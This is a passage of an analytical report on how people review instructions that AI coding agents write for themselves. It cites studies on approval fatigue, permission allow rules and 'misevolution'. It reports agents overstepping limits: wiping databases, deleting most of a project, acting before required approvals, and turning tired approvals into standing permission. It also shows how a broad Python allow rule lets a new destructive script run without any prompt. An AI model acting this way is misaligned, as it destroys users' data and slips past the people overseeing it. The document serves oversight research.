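A small company will rarely have 100 deployments to test with, but it can learn more from a few runs if it reads what the agent did in each as well as counting the passes. *SELFEVOSKILL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to revise skills. An agent does the same job with and without the skill. A model then compares the commands and files from the two runs and links the differences to particular passages in the skill. If the agent pushes code straight to the main branch only when it has the skill, the passage about pushing needs attention, but if it does so in both runs, the skill is probably not the cause.

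The model edits the passages it has identified and then tries another pair of runs, for up to five rounds. If an edit makes the agent's behaviour worse or breaks a stated task requirement, the software restores the last acceptable version. The revisions use no benchmark scores or test results. In one case, a skill for removing names from documents rejected any result that kept less than 80 per cent of the text, although the task required only 60 per cent. Comparing the runs identified the passage that set this limit, and correcting it turned a failure into a pass.

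On 89 SkillsBench tasks, agents averaged 40.9 per cent with no skill, 56.7 with the human-curated skill and 73.9 with the revised skill. Gao and colleagues counted the better of two attempts in every condition, so a user who gets one attempt should expect lower scores. They also tested each revised skill on the same task it was revised for. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can fit a skill to a particular task, but little evidence about whether the revised skill would help with other tasks, which somebody approving a reusable skill needs to know.

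The run without the skill does seem worthwhile. In a separate comparison with another model, average scores were 64.0 per cent when the method compared runs with and without the skill, and 59.4 per cent when both runs used it. On a task about scheduling power stations, the method without a skill-free run attributed a failure to the skill and rewrote it, and the new version scored zero. When the method included a skill-free run, it found that the agent did worse without the skill and left the skill unchanged.

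However, agents don't always follow correct instructions, so a reviewer who approves a good procedure still relies on the agent to carry it out. Gao and colleagues examined 25 tasks that agents still failed with the revised skills. In 14 of them, the skill contained the right guidance but the agent did not follow it properly.

For deploy-staging, a single pair of runs with a failing migration might show that the agent wipes the database only when it has the skill, but not that the sales team needs the data in it. Gao and colleagues include a safety check that can block an edit, such as one that exposes passwords, but they say that neither this nor their check of task requirements replaces human review before anyone deploys a revised skill outside a sandbox.

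### The separate gain from fewer interruptions

Another reason people often let an agent work without approvals is that it doesn't have to stop and wait. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, argues that coding agents solve many problems by trying things until something works, and that asking a person to approve almost every command makes them far less effective. In one of his examples, an agent speeds up a slow database query by adding and removing indexes and timing the query after each change. If each attempt takes one minute and a person takes five minutes to notice and approve it, 20 attempts take two hours instead of 20 minutes.

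Willison bases this argument on experience and gives no measurements. He also calls unattended work dangerous, and recommends giving agents access to test or staging systems, where damage is easier to contain, and a tight spending limit, which he set at $5 in one experiment. But mistakes on a staging server aren't always safe, as the sales team's data shows.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project). In this mode, a classifier (a program that sorts commands into acceptable and risky ones) checks each action so that the user doesn't have to.

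The figure compares people who adopted the mode with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that the mode caused the difference. Developers who turned it on may already have been more productive, or may have had more work that suits an unattended agent. Pull requests also vary in size and value, so 25 per cent more of them need not mean 25 per cent more useful work. Some gain is plausible, though, because waiting for a person takes time. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

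Whatever its size, this gain comes from removing action approval. Adoption approval interrupts much less, because the agent can keep working while a draft skill awaits review. For example, holding deploy-staging for review would have delayed nothing until the next deployment. If the agent needs a new lesson for the rest of the same job, the lesson is usually still in the current conversation, so the agent can use it without saving a skill.

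## What reading a self-written instruction shows and misses

A company that reads deploy-staging, whether before the agent uses it or a week later, assumes that a reader can tell from the file what the agent will do. Nobody can tell that from reading a change to a model's parameters, so developers often present readable text as a safety feature in itself. Readable text makes an agent easier to correct, but it determines less of the agent's behaviour than a reader might expect.

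### What a person can do with text

A person can compare two versions of a skill and see which lines changed. Comparing a model before and after training gives an enormous list of slightly different numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule. After losing the sales team's data, the company could also search every agent's skills, notes and rule files for "reset" and find other instructions with the same fault. Software can scan those files for passwords or deletion commands.

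A tester can check either a written instruction or a retrained model, but can test a single instruction by removing it and running the task again, whereas a retrained model has to be tested as a whole. Written instructions can also be reversed one at a time. Restoring an old version of the deploy-staging instructions changes only that procedure, while a developer who goes back to a saved copy of the model's parameters loses everything the model has learned since.

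A person can often also trace a text's origin. Zhou and colleagues note that software work leaves a record of requests, changed lines and logged commands, so a developer can connect a saved rule with the job that produced it. They add that a successful job may include useless steps and a failed job may include a correct diagnosis, so knowing where a rule came from doesn't establish that it is right. They rank changes to stored resources as the easiest to attribute and reverse, followed by changes to the agent's program and then to its parameters. A rewritten harness is as readable as a memory note, but it affects so many decisions that a developer may struggle to connect a bad result with the line that caused it.

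### What AgentFactory's code leaves open

AgentFactory, the system that rewrote its own program for generating project descriptions, is a good test of the claim that readable instructions are safe. It saves each subagent, a small program for one kind of job, as Python code with a SKILL.md file that documents its purpose, inputs and use. Zhang and colleagues say users can therefore "inspect and audit any generated behavior before deployment". They advise reviewing exported subagents before adding them to production systems, but new subagents are usable immediately inside AgentFactory.

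This places the reading at the point where code moves to a system in which mistakes do more harm. That timing is reasonable, but AgentFactory's agents can already act outside their workspace. One test task, for example, was to book an online meeting through a browser.

Python has an advantage over prose because its meaning is fixed. A line that deletes a folder under a certain condition will do so whichever model is running the agent. Zhang and colleagues claim that users can audit behaviour, but some of the behaviour isn't in the file. The second version of the project-description program used a language model to work out which folder the user meant. A reviewer could find the call in the code, but couldn't know which folder the model would choose. The third version used a fixed text pattern instead, so a reviewer could work out by hand which folder the program would choose for any request.

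Reading a subagent's code shows even less about what it will do in a browser. A single line can start a loop in which a model decides what to click based on the web page it sees, perhaps in an account where the user is already logged in. Programs also call libraries and other programs, which their owners may update after the review, so a review covers only the versions of the file and the other code in use that day. AgentFactory can modify a saved subagent that fails on a new task, so the reviewed version may be out of date within an hour.

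Code that is easy to follow can still be unsafe, so a reviewer shouldn't trust a script just because it is short and tidy. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that the AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk security flaws. The study used older models, so the difference may have shrunk.

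### Prose depends on the model that follows it

Because step 4 of deploy-staging is written in prose, anyone at the company can read it, including the sales manager, who couldn't review a Python script but knows what is in the database. But a model has to find the text, interpret it and carry it out, and it may go wrong at each point.

An agent may never open the instruction file. In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) installed a relevant skill for each task and found that agents read it only about 48 per cent of the time. Explicitly telling agents to use the skill raised this to 94 per cent, but they still skipped or contradicted some of its steps.

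*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a skill agents follow once they have opened it. The researchers wrote 177 tasks for 79 real skills and ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. They scored only requirements that a strong model would not have met without the skill, so that they could attribute compliance to the skill. The best combinations of model and harness satisfied only 64 per cent of the required steps, weighted by importance. Agents would presumably do better on the routine steps that the scoring excluded.

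The same text also had different effects in different settings. GPT-5.5 satisfied 63 per cent of the requirements in Claude Code and 49 per cent in Codex. Installing nine unrelated skills beside the relevant one made agents less likely to open any skill. Han and colleagues also found that agents that followed a skill only partly tended to do worse on the task than agents with no skill, because they committed to the prescribed tools or format and then didn't finish the procedure. So even if a reviewer approves a sound skill and nobody edits it, the agent can work less well after a change of model.

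Some of the most dangerous mistakes involve how one step depends on another. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 86 test cases, built from public skills, in which one clause limits or completes another. One skill required the agent to delete patients' notes after processing them, but the agent did the main job and left the notes on disk. Across six combinations of model and harness, agents broke such rules in 35 to 70 per cent of cases. The researchers chose cases likely to cause serious failures, and some requests put mild pressure on the agent to finish the job, so these are not rates for everyday work.

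Unclear writing was only part of the problem. Three people read each of 12 skills from these cases, and a majority agreed on the safe action for every skill, although they knew which rule was at issue. When the researchers rewrote the skills to make the important conditions stand out, violations fell from 11 cases to 5. A reviewer can help by improving the wording, but can't assume that an agent will follow an instruction just because a careful person would.

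Chen and colleagues found that agents acted before meeting a precondition, such as getting approval before sending an email, in 38 to 86 per cent of the relevant cases. They broke instructions about what to do after a failure in no more than 18 per cent of cases. The "stop and ask" repair to step 4 is an instruction of this second kind, because it applies after a failed migration, so the agent would probably obey it. But if the company must not lose the data, it should also take away the agent's permission to reset the database.

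Turning prose into code makes the order of steps much more reliable. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) used a model to translate 11 skills for regulated work into programs that run the steps in the required order and call a model only where a step needs judgement. Agents working from the original text met 26 to 54 per cent of the applicable requirements on average, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 5's translated programs, all four models met 100 per cent. GPT-5 scored the runs and could see the program's structure as well as the record of each run, which may have favoured the programs. But the gap is so large that this probably explains little of it.

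The programs still contain judgements that nobody can check in advance. One skill requires a signed privacy agreement before the agent sends patient data to another company. A program can block the transfer until the agreement is in place, but a model has to classify the record as patient data first, and if it fails to do so, the block doesn't apply. Requirements can also be lost when the prose is translated into programs. GPT-5.6-Sol's programs omitted 2.5 per cent of the mandatory requirements, so a person who had reviewed only the prose would not have reviewed what the agent ran.

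### Why a careful reader can miss a fault

A reader usually starts with the description, which may be wrong. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners four files to review, including one with a function that converts Celsius to Kelvin but has a description that mentions Fahrenheit. In a skill, a wrong description can mislead both the reader and the agent, which uses it to decide when to load the file. An agent can create this fault unintentionally by changing a script without updating the description.

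Other faults come from the author's unstated assumptions. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) notes that a skill can mislead an agent when its assumptions don't match the task. Step 4 assumes that the staging database contains nothing worth keeping, but the file never says so, so the reader has to think of it.

Steps that are each acceptable can also combine badly, especially when they are in separate files. Suppose one skill copies recent customer records to staging to make tests realistic, and another sends outside contractors a link to the staging site so they can check the design. Together they give contractors access to customer data, but a reviewer who reads one file at a time has no reason to object to either. Checking every pair soon becomes impractical, since an agent with 30 skills has 435 pairs.

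Studies of AI-written code suggest that people overlook serious faults. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), developers worked with an AI assistant in 14 coding sessions, and only two developers caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that the code let any user change another user's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether anything else was wrong. A developer's confidence that code is secure also isn't much evidence that it is. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced fully secure code, with or without AI help, yet most believed they had.

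Labelling text as machine-written may not help much. Khojah and colleagues told participants that certain passages were AI-generated, though people had written all of them. Participants looked at the labelled passages longer, up to 60 per cent longer for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough inspection. The researchers didn't measure how many faults people found, so the extra time may still have been useful.

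### Reviewing deploy-staging line by line

Suppose the agent had saved this slightly longer version on Thursday:

```
---
name: deploy-staging
description: Puts the current build on the staging server.
---
1. Run the test suite. Stop if a test fails.
2. Load staging.env before building.
3. Run scripts/migrate.sh, then restart the service.
4. If the migration fails, reset the staging database
   and run the migration again.
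5. Check that the home page shows the new build number.
```

The description is accurate but leaves out the possible deletion. Step 1 is fine. Step 2 refers to a settings file, which the reader should open to check that it contains the address of the staging database, not the customers' database. Step 3 refers to a script, so someone who reads only SKILL.md has not finished the review. If the script starts the company's migration tool and reports a failure when the tool takes more than a minute, the reader would find nothing wrong with it.

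A reader can see the fault in step 4, which deletes a database without making a copy or asking anyone. Step 5 wouldn't reveal the loss, since the home page can show the right build number even when the database is empty.

The other fault is in step 3, and a reader could hardly detect it from the text. The old version of the application is still running during the migration. One of its background jobs works through the customer table and locks it, which stops other programs from changing it until the job ends. When the table is full, the migration waits for more than a minute and fails. After a reset the table is empty, so the job ends at once and the migration succeeds. The agent correctly observed that a reset lets the migration succeed, but it misunderstood why. The remedy is to stop the old version before migrating.

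Many migrations run safely while the service is live. The order of the steps is a fault here only because of a lock in the application's code and the number of records in the table. Neither is in the skill, so an experienced reader might ask whether the service should stop first but couldn't tell from reading it that the order is wrong.

A scanner that looks for known deletion commands would probably pass step 4, because the agent chooses the actual command later. A model acting as the scanner would probably flag the reset, which is a familiar kind of mistake. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught all five textbook bugs every time. For bugs that required knowledge missing from the code, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The lock is one of these, so the scanner would be unlikely to find it without the application's code. Models miss some familiar faults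 too. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewing their own code flagged 70 of 89 pieces that contained proven security flaws.

A trial run on a copy of the staging server could reveal both faults, provided the copy resembles the real server. If its database is nearly empty, the migration finishes in time, the agent never reaches step 4 and the skill looks sound. If the database is full and the old version is running, the migration fails and the agent wipes the data. A tester who checks the data will notice the loss, but will need the log to discover the lock. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) argues more generally that pass rates don't show which instructions an agent followed. One clean run is also weak evidence that a prose skill is safe. If an agent carries out a harmful step only half the time, there is a one-in-eight chance that it will skip the step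 in three consecutive runs.

| Method | Step 4 deletes the data | Step 3 migrates while the old version runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Can see it in the text | Can ask about the order, but can't see the lock |
| Scanner | A list of commands probably misses it; a model probably flags it | Probably misses it without the application's code |
| Trial run | Reveals it if the migration fails and someone checks the data | Reveals the failure if the database is full; the log is needed for the cause |

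Reading the instruction and testing it in a trial run work better together. If a reader has already removed step 4, the trial run stops at the failed migration, and the tester has to find out why it failed. If step 4 is still there, the reset makes the deployment succeed, which hides the lock.

### Reading before or after adoption

Someone who reads deploy-staging on Thursday and someone who reads it the following Monday see the same ten lines, and either can object to step 4. The Monday reader is more likely to discover the lock because they also have the log of Friday's deployment. Waiting allows broader validation, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but only if someone runs tests during the wait.

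Being able to read the file is therefore not a reason to prefer approval over immediate use. A person who wants the agent to start at once can read and correct the file later, and a person who wants to approve it first can read it before the agent uses it. Requiring approval changes when the person reads the file, but it doesn't make the lock visible or make an agent more likely to obey step 1.

One objection is that approval also makes someone look at the instruction, while a later reading may never happen. This objection has some merit, since people often don't review agents' work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found no record of human review for 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests. But a person can approve a skill without reading it, and a company can set aside half an hour each Monday for reading new ones. According to *Who Approved This?*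 (2026), large organisations already avoid having to check every change before it goes in, partly by testing after submission. This works well when a bad change does little harm before the tests catch it and is easy to withdraw.

Those conditions hold for many skills. If a skill gives build folders confusing names, the reader on Monday can correct the skill and rename the folders with little lost. But delay can make a correction harder. After several successful resets, the agent might save a memory note that staging data is disposable, then write a backup skill that leaves staging out. The reviewer on Thursday needs to delete only step 4, but someone correcting the problem a month later also has to find the note and the backup skill.

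The timing of a review matters most when the agent will use the text before anyone reads it and the result can't be undone. The sales team loses its data on Friday. On Monday the company can restore the skill but not the data. A reviewer on Thursday would probably have missed the lock, but could still have saved the data by deleting step 4 and removing the agent's permission to reset the database. Friday's deployment would then have failed, and someone would have had to find out why.

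## How well people approve what agents propose

A reviewer on Thursday had to notice step 4 and see what was wrong with it to save the sales team's data. Researchers have measured how often people stop bad proposals, though mostly for single commands and code changes. The rate varies widely with how many requests people get and how clearly each one describes what will happen.

### One dangerous command in each session

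When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it also published an experiment on how people approve agents' actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving the command did no damage.

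The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

Using both human approval and a classifier makes sense if people catch many commands that the classifier misses. In this experiment, the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers stopped, so requiring consent from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. But classifiers recognise clearly dangerous commands most easily. A person may also know things that the command doesn't reveal, such as what the sales team keeps on the staging server, and the experiment didn't test that.

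The rate for developers in general may not be 13.6 per cent. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and its account omits the list of commands and the number of safe commands that testers refused. The testers were also working in code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment matters. A developer who sees the name of the company's database in a command has more reason to stop. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the general rate could be higher or lower.

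The published experiment also can't show how much of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is due to fatigue, though fatigue probably explains some of it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, and they might have missed the command at any point in the session.

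### Fewer requests in plainer language

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94 per cent of the required ones.

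That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were very different. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the recipient, amount or data involved, so participants didn't have to work out what a command would do. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one appears. The actions were also milder, and some participants may have approved them because they liked the idea. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

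Yan had another 44 participants work with a model that screened the actions first. The model passed 10 of the 18 actions to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, so reducing the number of prompts didn't noticeably improve their decisions. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. The result suggests that people approve some bad requests for reasons other than fatigue, and that sending them only suspicious requests doesn't ensure they'll refuse the bad ones.

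The remaining 35 participants made their decisions in advance, which is closer to approving a skill. Before the day began, each participant set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved most of the unrequested actions. The table compares their approvals with those of the group that had no rules and decided on every action.

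| Unrequested action | Approved by people without rules | Approved by people who had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
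| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

The groups aren't perfectly comparable. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its requests, so the last column leaves out some of the most cautious participants. Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, although the original random sample gave a similar overall result. Even counting the actions stopped by "never" rules, the rule-setting group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, and its members felt no less in control than the other participants.

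This weakens the "stop and ask" repair to step 4 of deploy-staging. The colleague who gets the question on Friday can find out about the sales team's data, but wants the build on the server, and saying yes is the quickest way to get it there. If the agent asks only "Migration failed. Reset the staging database?", the colleague has to think of checking the data. The skill could tell the agent to also say when someone last changed the data and how many records the reset would delete. Yan's experiment can't show that this would help, because every group saw equally clear descriptions, but the colleague would at least see the relevant facts.

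### Approvals in everyday work

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and suspects that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this. If only two commands in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent, and so does someone who refuses two at random. The tester experiment is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

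Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. A plan describes in prose what the agent intends to do, and the user has just described the job, so the two are easy to compare. Users also see fewer plans than commands. But a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. The 39 per cent figure shows that many people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, which is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

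Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (77 per cent) said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A tired user who still does this may stop a harmful request, although in Anthropic's experiment most testers let a clearly dangerous command through.

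The interviews suggest that approval fatigue and time pressure are separate causes of carelessness. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver something, so they read none of it and tested it afterwards. Time pressure can affect even the first approval of the day, so reducing the number of prompts would help the second participant less than the first.

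Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that keeps memory notes can make the same mistake. After a user has clicked "yes" to several database resets, the agent might save "The user is happy for the staging database to be reset" as a standing instruction and stop asking, even though the user may only have been tired or rushed. A reviewer who finds a note like that should check whether anyone actually said so or the agent inferred it from approvals.

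Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secrets, connecting to the internet and running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

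Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' actions more closely. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but it gives little support to the idea that telling staff about accidents would improve approvals.

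Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive files without checking them carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs. All of these figures are self-reported. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can also be sensible.

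### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

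These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag as well as on what goes wrong. Suppose severe harm occurs in six of every 100,000 sessions in both modes, and the systems flag all six. If they also flag 94 harmless sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 244 in automatic mode, severe harm will appear in 6 per cent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of flagged automatic ones. The published difference would then not show which mode is safer.

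Users also choose their mode, and if they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves, manual sessions will include more work that could cause severe harm. The model's grades could also be wrong, though the errors would have to favour auto mode to create the gap. The comparison is evidence against the idea that manual approval reliably prevents severe harm, since such harm appeared in sessions where someone had approved the agent's actions, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents more.

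### Permission for scripts that don't exist yet

Many users reduce the number of prompts by writing rules that allow certain commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had manually created a rule of this kind for shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed everything run by an interpreter, such as Python. (Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 43 per cent is a share of all these users or of those with a rule. If it is the latter, about 21 per cent of all active users had one.)

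The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts Python, whatever file it runs. A user might create the rule after approving a harmless script that counts errors in a log. A month later the agent writes `reset_staging.py`, which deletes the staging database, and runs it with `python reset_staging.py`. The command matches the rule, so no prompt appears. The user has consented to a script that nobody has read and that didn't exist when they created the rule.

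Python scripts can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs, so a rule that allows all Python allows nearly everything. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. If an agent writes its own scripts, a person who accepts the rule approves in advance every Python script the agent later writes.

Moving the database reset into a script, a sensible precaution, triggers an approval prompt in Microsoft's Agent Framework when script approval is on. In Claude Code, it would remove the prompt for a user with a rule allowing Python commands. A company may let new skills take effect immediately because it expects a person to approve each dangerous command later. It needs to check every user's allow rules first, because they may let those commands run without approval. Claude Code's auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they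 apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Some users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), shows the consequences by collecting 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Among the reports of harm and attacks that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent of the losses were at least partly permanent.

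Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the request. A few reports involved both problems. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine command for installing software, but what the command would do depended on the code inside the file. In another example from the same study, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a dense line of shell code and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user who accepted that offer would have approved many later edits as well as this one.

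A permission can also outlast the reason for it. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. That was reasonable for the job, but nobody switched the protection back on, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

Zhong and colleagues had an agent label the reports and reviewed its labels by hand. Their study explains how review fails, but public reports can't show how often it fails, because people are more likely to post about a lost home folder than about a prompt that saved one. The number of unattended cases also doesn't show that working without prompts is riskier. These 80 cases make up 28 per cent of the reports, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. The comparison is rough because the products and periods differ, but it is a reason not to assume that a prompt would have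 prevented all 80 accidents. Users might also have approved the commands anyway.

### When the number of changes grows

Code review is like skill review, and unlike command approval, in that the reviewer reads text that will stay in use, usually with no agent waiting for an answer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of 196,212 pull requests to follow 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

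The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

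The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, which suggests that reviewers hadn't become lazy. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, a commented share of 21 per cent amounted to roughly 1.7 times as many commented pull requests as before. People seem to have kept up their detailed reviewing, while most of the extra pull requests received a silent approval or no human review at all. A silent approval may follow a careful reading or a glance, and the records don't show which.

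He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those with the AI label were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments, so reviewers were not simply approving AI-written code without checking it. The volume of work is a more likely explanation for the decline. Part of the decline was also deliberate, because late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

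The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, and authors weren't unusually likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. A supporter of immediate use could take this as a sign that the missing reviews would have prevented few problems. He et al. are more cautious because their measures don't capture undetected defects, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. Those measures would also miss the lock in deploy-staging, because nobody has a reason to reverse a skill that seems to work.

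One company with no limit on its AI spending may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers a partial check using data from public code projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Most contributors to these projects seem to have continued to have their work reviewed, which suggests that the decline at He and colleagues' company isn't inevitable.

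An agent that proposes a skill after every task could put its owner in the same position as those reviewers. If the agent produces 12 drafts a week and the owner reads only three properly, the other nine will either wait or be approved and go live without a proper reading.

### How far this applies to skills

A search found no study that measured how well people review lasting instructions an agent has written for itself, although one may exist. The nearest match is *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), in which students used a scanner's findings to help them judge skills before installation. One example was a skill that writes its own instructions by adding reminders to its SKILL.md file for use in later work. The researchers surveyed the students before and after the class to measure changes in their confidence and their reasoning about permissions,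 but a student may become more confident without catching more faults.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills whose maintainers usually start with a model's draft, read it through and test the basic procedure where they can. They say that this doesn't validate the scientific content, and they don't report how many faults their reading catches or misses.

Among the figures for everyday use, plan review is probably the best comparison for skill review. Plans and skills both describe in prose the steps an agent hasn't yet taken, and a person can read either without decoding a command. Skill review can also wait until the reviewer has a quiet moment. If an agent proposes only one or two skills a week, the reviewer should do much better than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt.

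But a skill is in one way harder to judge than a plan. A user can check a plan against the job at hand, whereas a reviewer who reads step 4 of a skill on Thursday has to imagine the deployments that might go wrong. The harm also seems remote, because approving the file doesn't delete anything. People who reject 39 per cent of plans may therefore reject far fewer skills, even if they review them just as carefully.

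Neither 13.6 nor 39 per cent is a fair estimate of how often people would catch a faulty skill. The first figure comes from frequent command prompts in someone else's code, and the second counts every kind of disagreement. Researchers could measure the rate with an experiment like Anthropic's, in which they give people real drafts at a realistic pace, add a fault such as the database reset to one of them, and count how many reviewers object to it. They would also need to count the sound drafts that people refuse, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault but leaves the agent with no skills.

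## What goes wrong when self-written instructions go unreviewed

When nobody has properly read an agent's instructions, almost the only evidence for them is the jobs that produced them. Some instructions will be wrong, and the agent will repeat the error in later jobs. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this problem "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The term means that an agent changes itself in ways that nobody intended and that may do harm. Other researchers have since measured it in newer agents.

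The figures come from experiments, so they show how these failures happen but not how often they have hurt anyone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, discusses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but does not attribute it to anything the agents had taught themselves. When a Cursor user lost most of a project, a person had chosen the dangerous setting. A documented loss that began with an agent's own saved instruction would be better evidence than either incident.

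### A mistake that becomes a rule

Agents often decide what to keep based on whether a job went well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions in memory when they earn good feedback, then retrieve them for similar requests. If a mistake earned good feedback, the agent may repeat it.
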